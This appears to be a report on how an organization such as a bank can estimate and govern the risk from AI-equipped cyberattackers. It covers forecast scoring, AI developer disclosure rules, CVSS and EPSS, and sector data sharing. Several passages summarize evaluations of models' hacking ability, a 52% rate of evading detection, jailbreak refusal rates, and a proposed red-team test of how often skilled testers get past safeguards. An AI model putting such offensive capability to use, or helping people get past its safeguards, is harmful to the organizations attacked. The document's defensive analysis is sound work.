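| The bank records six or more serious attempts in a quarter | Attempts per year |
| An attacker gets past the second stage | The chances of passing the later stages |
| The bank replaces a major system, loses key security staff or changes an important supplier | The stages and costs affected |

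The third trigger's threshold of six attempts in a quarter is a compromise. At the baseline of 10 attempts a year, about 4% of quarters would have six or more by chance. At 20 attempts a year, the rate for AI-equipped attackers, about 38% would. A lower threshold would catch a real increase sooner but cause more false alarms. When a trigger is met, the organization should redo its calculation before deciding whether to buy anything.

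### Scoring forecasts

The head of security should also write down forecasts to test the estimate's assumptions. Each needs a date, a probability and an event specific enough for two people to agree on whether it happened. "AI attacks will get worse" has none of these. The NCSC's forecast of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years could qualify if the bank first defined its ambiguous terms, but the deadline is too far away to help with next year's decisions.

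The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score such forecasts in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In this example, the head of security makes four forecasts in December 2026 and scores them at the end of June 2027. The outcomes are invented.

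| Forecast for the first half of 2027 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI reports that an open-weight model has completed Zero Energy | 60% | Happened | 0.16 |
| The bank records six or more serious attempts in a quarter | 20% | Did not happen | 0.04 |
| A main supplier has an outage lasting over a day | 30% | Happened | 0.49 |
| A regulator sets the bank a deadline for patching critical flaws | 10% | Did not happen | 0.01 |
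| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.175 |

The score is better than always saying 50%, but four forecasts are too few to show much skill. If no open-weight model had completed Zero Energy, the score would have been 0.225. Separating skill from luck would take dozens of forecasts, so the bank could have several people forecast the same events and score their forecasts for years. Until then, the bank can still learn from individual errors. The largest was about the supplier, so the head of security should check whether the bank has also underestimated the risk from other suppliers.

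Brier's method also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

### Learning from near misses

Serious breaches are too rare to correct the estimate quickly. The chance of a year without one is 93% in the baseline and 76% against AI-equipped attackers, a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. Such a year would therefore lower a 32% probability of AI-equipped attackers only to about 28%.

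Near misses happen more often. For each serious attempt, the bank should record how far the attacker got, how long staff took to notice, what stopped the attack and whether there were signs that the attacker used AI. It should also note whether the defense worked as planned or somebody happened to notice a strange message.

Suppose the bank records 12 attempts in 2027, and five of them gain a foothold. That result is about three times as likely if the chance of a foothold is 0.3, the estimate for AI-equipped attackers, than if it is the baseline 0.2. Even if all five attacks then fail, the bank learns more from them than from knowing only that it had no breach that year. Before relying on the result, the bank should check whether staff have become better at noticing footholds, which would raise the count even if attackers had not improved.

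### What the directors should see

The directors need one page they can compare with the previous quarter's. In *Board and management briefing*, the lawyers Bloch, Guyot and colleagues suggest that directors ask whether managers have put a figure on the possible losses and how the board will know if the risk changes. The example bank's page for December 2026 might look like this.

| Question | Answer |
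|---|---|
| How likely is a serious breach in the next 12 months? | About 12%: 7% in the baseline, 24% against AI-equipped attackers |
| How likely are AI-equipped attackers? | About 32%, and plausibly anywhere from 11% to 60% |
| What is the expected yearly loss? | About $1 million: $0.6 million in the baseline, $2 million against AI-equipped attackers (90% range $0.1–8 million) |
| What has changed? | AISI's test raised the probability of AI-equipped attackers from 8% to 32% |
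| What should the bank do? | Start rehearsing recovery from backups; do not buy the email and login protection yet |
| What would change that advice? | A probability above 65%, or a breach cost above about $9 million even after rehearsals |

The range of 11% to 60% includes the original break-even of 39%, so the directors can see that reasonable people could disagree about the purchase. The bank should keep each quarter's page, along with the reasons for its decisions. Bloch and colleagues recommend such records as protection in a lawsuit, but the records also help the bank find out later which assumption was wrong.

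### Common failures

Most of these failures leave signs that a director or auditor could notice without being an expert on AI.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting the same test several times | The estimate rises after each news story, but the claim records all name the same origin |
| Confusing capability with threat | The paper for directors quotes test scores but doesn't say which attackers have the model |
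| Relying on sellers | Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection, a habit that worries APRA |
| Working backward from a budget | The probability changes after the price arrives, though there is no new evidence |
| Making forecasts that nobody can score | People argue afterwards about whether the event happened |
| Treating a quiet year as proof of safety | The bank cuts spending because it had no breach, without checking the near misses |
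| Patching everything as an emergency | Outages increase, but staff fix the most dangerous flaws no sooner |
| Estimating without acting | Triggers occur and staff recalculate, but nobody records a decision |

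## Standard disclosures and shared services that would help

The head of security spent weeks reconstructing facts that a developer, an evaluator or an agency already had. Thousands of other organizations are doing the same work. Developers could reduce it by disclosing more, and sector bodies could do much of the rest once for everyone.

### What developers must disclose, and to whom

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, developers write a Model Report for any model that could pose risks on a European scale. The report must include every relevant test result, how the developer ran and scored each test, how the model compares with humans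 and earlier versions, and the limits of its safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

A Model Report could fill many of the gaps in the bank's claim records, but the bank can't read it. Developers give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they put the model on the market. They publish only a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The summary must leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

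Incident reports also go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure that its model's involvement led to, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports could become the best evidence of what attackers do with AI, but a hospital would learn of them only if an authority passed on a warning.

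A bank that builds a model into its own products can also request the developer's technical documentation, and should normally get it within 14 days. However, the standard form covers topics such as training data and energy use, and has no field for what attackers could do with the model.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to documents is not enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Keeping a model in-house may not exempt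 it from the Act, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

In the United States, the main rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but the public will see only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

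SB 53 also leaves out most of the harms that worry the bank. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A serious breach at the example bank would cost less than $10 million. A model could therefore multiply the bank's losses without posing a catastrophic risk under the law.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its oversight office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The department could therefore use what it learns from developers to advise banks, as far as confidentiality allows.

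Three federal proposals would mainly inform the government. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up evaluations under a new regulator. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December.

### Standards for reporting tests

Published reports can still omit what a reader needs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed some questions and added new companies between the two years, so the fall doesn't prove that any one developer became more secretive. The index also covers many topics besides safety, such as training data, so even IBM's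 score is weak evidence of how well it reports hacking tests.

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of AI models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in 2025 with advice from 23 experts, initially for tests of chemical and biological threats. A developer that follows it explains which threat a test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how people did on the same tasks. It comes with a three-page template, and most of its questions would also suit hacking tests. STREAM is designed to help readers judge whether a test was rigorous, but a hospital also needs to know what the result implies for an organization with human defenders and old equipment.

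The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities. Common methods would make system cards easier to compare. The forum's members have also agreed to share information about threats and worrying capabilities with one another, but the agreement doesn't extend to banks or hospitals.

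### What the scoring of software flaws can teach

Security teams have faced a similar problem with software flaws. For years, many relied on a severity score that did not measure how likely an attack was.

That score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. It runs from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more is "critical". In version 3.1, which many organizations still use, the basic score for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component is:

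score = ease of attack + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet, without a login or any special conditions, and gain complete control. The ease of attack is 3.89 and the impact is 5.87, so the flaw scores 9.8. If the attacker needed local access to the machine, the ease of attack would fall to 2.52 and the score to 8.4.

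Neither figure depends on whether criminals are interested in the flaw. FIRST tells users to adjust the basic score for current threats and for their own systems, but many use it unadjusted. In 2014 Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared severity scores with records of real attacks and found that fixing flaws just because they had high scores was no better than choosing flaws at random.

FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the missing probability. It uses machine learning to find what exploited flaws have had in common, such as the type of software and whether someone has published working attack code. It then estimates daily, for each known flaw, the probability that attackers will try to exploit it somewhere in the next 30 days.

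FIRST compared the two scores on 139,473 flaws, of which attackers tried to exploit 3,852 in the 30 days after 1 October 2023.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws it would have covered | Share of fixes that dealt with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

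The EPSS rule required less than a twentieth of the work but missed more than a third of the exploited flaws. A bank could use a lower threshold for its most critical systems. It can't treat an EPSS figure as its own chance of being attacked, because the figure counts attempts anywhere in the world. EPSS also covers only published flaws, so it has no score for one that an attacker's AI model has just discovered.

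CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which began in 2021, lists flaws that attackers have used. CISA adds a flaw if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear way to deal with it. US civilian agencies must then fix it by a deadline. An entry is much firmer evidence than a prediction, but it comes only after someone has been attacked.

Developers' risk tiers give outsiders something like CVSS for AI models, but there is nothing like EPSS or the catalogue. The tiers don't show which models attackers use: a model rated "Critical" may be available only to a few vetted testers, while criminals break into hospitals with an unrated one. Nobody could build an equivalent of EPSS yet, because it would need thousands of confirmed cases of misuse. CISA or the NCSC could start an equivalent of the catalogue now. Each entry would name the model, the stage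 of the attack it helped with and the evidence that attackers used it. Fixed rules for what counts would avoid the main weakness of CrowdStrike's 89% figure.

### A one-page disclosure

The example bank needs only one page with the facts its estimate uses, not a full Model Report. In the table below, the GPT-6 Astra entries come from the results described in earlier sections, and "not stated" means those results don't include the figure.

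| Field | Estimate it feeds | Entry for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model, and with which safeguards | Whether criminals can get it directly | Strongest hacking features limited to a small group of testers |
| Date the developer first had a model this capable, including internal ones | Start of the access lag | No later than 1 September 2026, when OpenAI rated it "Critical" |
| Success from outside a network | Chance of a foothold | Not stated |
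| Success at avoiding detection | Chance of running hacking tools unnoticed | 52% in Irregular's tests |
| Hardest network taken over from a foothold | Chance of taking over an administrator's account | Zero Energy, in 11 of 11 completed runs, with no human defenders |
| Success against human defenders | Chance of serious harm before staff intervene | Not stated |
| Cost per success | Attempts per year | Median of $429 on Zero Energy |
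| Help to a moderately skilled criminal | Attempts per year, and chance of a foothold | Not stated |
| Share of persistent attackers who get past the safeguards | Chance that criminals misuse the guarded model | Not stated; the model refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests |
| Confirmed misuse, by type of victim | Attempts per year | Not stated |
| Who ran each test | Likelihood ratio, without double counting | OpenAI, Irregular and AISI |
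| Events that would make the page out of date | When to estimate again | Not stated |

Half of the twelve fields lack the figure the bank needs. The best-documented ability is taking over a network from a foothold, but judging by the bank's simulation, better data on the number of attempts would improve its estimate much more than better data on that ability. A developer could therefore help the bank more by counting confirmed misuse than by running its model on another undefended range. The largest unknown is the cost of a breach, which no developer can supply.

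The field on persistent attackers would report how often they succeed, in place of the refusal rate. An evaluator could give 50 skilled testers a week each to get a complete attack out of the model with its safeguards on, while the developer remained free to close their accounts. If five succeeded, the success rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%. The bank had no such data when it guessed how likely criminals were to get the capability by bypassing a model's safeguards.

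### Objections to disclosing more

Criminals could use a published failure rate to find the developer with the weakest safeguards. The rest of the page would help them less, because it describes results rather than methods, and they can already compare open-weight models by trying them. To limit the risk, developers could release the page in tiers. Everyone would see the capability results, and vetted staff at sector bodies would also see how often the safeguards failed and against what kind of attempt. Regulators and evaluators would get the full records. The example bank would then depend on its sector body for the sensitive fields, which is still better than guessing.

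Developers might also manipulate the results on the page to avoid regulation or attract attention. Outside evaluators can limit this by using tasks they have never published and reporting every run. The EU's random samples would also help, because readers could see whether a model failed at a hard step or lacked the right tools.

Developers could fill in most of the fields easily, since they already run the tests or hold the data. Measuring how much a model helps people is expensive, because it takes trials like the one by Hong and colleagues. It would make sense to require such trials only when a model does much better than its predecessors on cheaper tests.

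The hardest problem to avoid is that disclosures go out of date quickly. The EU Code requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a replacement is imminent. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will be 2.4 times as long after six months (2^(6/4.7)). The Code therefore also requires an update when further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what a model can do. The one-page disclosure should have the same triggers. Even an old page would still be of some use, because the bank could use September's page to judge what criminals might have the following spring.

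### How cryptographers turned a claim into advice

Disclosures help only if someone can interpret them. In November 2026, a group of cryptographers showed how experts can quickly interpret disclosures for everyone else.

Anthropic used an internal model to study lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two of the US government's new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, belong to this family. Anthropic shared its results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November and published them on 30 November. Between those dates, false claims spread on social media that RSA, a widely used older method, had been broken (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

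CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, explains that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best attacks already known. Against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The attack does show that one way of making such systems larger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA grow differently, by adding more components of a fixed size.

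Most organizations couldn't have worked that out from the papers, but they could follow the advice. The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break existing encryption. Organizations should choose the highest security level each application can support and build systems that let them replace a method quickly. The group also expected the attack to improve, so it did not say its reassurance was permanent.

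A day later, the security company Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), which gave separate answers for organizations that already used the standards and those still planning to. On 3 December the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It also urged organizations to speed up the transition, starting with their most critical systems (NIST, 2026). NIST has a reason to defend its own standards, but its confidence is more persuasive because CIRG had reached a similar conclusion.

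That same week, the public had to make sense of another discovery without such help. On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the affected methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI then said that their unpublished research posed no immediate threat to the public, but they recommended a faster transition (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

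Experts had to guess. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) inferred from the National Security Agency's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and considered RSA a possible stopgap. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected other views. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one elliptic curve was broken. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The warnings from Valsorda, Prince and Schneier may all go back to the same private disclosure.

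Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed, expensive replacement of encryption that could disrupt important systems. NIST's statement did not resolve the uncertainty because it didn't appear to address the private findings. Soghoian argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and allow them to talk, so they could say which systems to replace first without explaining how to attack them. For now, the bank can list where it uses the older methods and ask suppliers when they will support the new ones. It can start with data that must stay secret for years, because attackers may already be collecting encrypted data to read later.

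A similar panel could assess claims about hacking. Its task would be harder than checking a proof, which mathematicians can do line by line, because the meaning of a hacking test depends on the target and the defenders. The panel would need the test logs as well as the results, and funding that doesn't come from developers. It should also ask developers, as CIRG did, what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Readers could then tell a system that withstood months of attack from one that nobody seriously tested.

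### Sharing the work

Sector information-sharing bodies, such as Health-ISAC for hospitals and FS-ISAC for financial firms, are the obvious organizations to interpret claims about AI. If 1,000 banks each spent ten hours tracing and recording the same test, they would spend 10,000 hours on work that two analysts at a sector body could do more carefully in 40. But if the analysts made a mistake, all 1,000 banks might repeat it, so the sector body should publish its reasoning and the source of each claim, and leave each member to estimate its own exposure.

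Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department with software organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. At the launch in July, the government had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a reporting tool designed to spot duplicate reports and help confirm that flaws are real, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

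Removing duplicates matters because several companies may use similar models to search the same software and report the same flaw. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle would also help with threat estimates if it published how many AI-discovered flaws attackers later exploited.

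Insurers have the data on losses that individual organizations lack. The example bank expects 0.072 serious breaches a year in the baseline and 0.27 against AI-equipped attackers, so it could take years to learn which is closer. Among 1,000 similar banks, those rates would produce about 18 or 68 breaches a quarter, a difference that would be obvious within months. Several large insurers founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to pool data on cyber losses. If insurers published the number of claims by sector and by how the attacker got in, the bank could check its baseline against real breaches. However, claims can take months to arrive, and insurers that want to raise prices have a reason to emphasize bad news.

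Organizations could also share the cost of tests. The security company's test against human defenders was worth about $60,000 to the example bank. If such a test cost $1 million, no regional bank would buy it alone. Fifty banks could share one for $20,000 each, but the test network would resemble each bank's own network less closely. Suppose this lowered the chance that the attack in the test succeeds from 90% to 80% if models can usually beat the bank's defenses, and raised it from 30% to 40% if they can't. The test would then be worth about $29,000 to the example bank, still more than its share of the cost. A water company would learn little from that test and would do better to join other utilities in building a copy of a control system.
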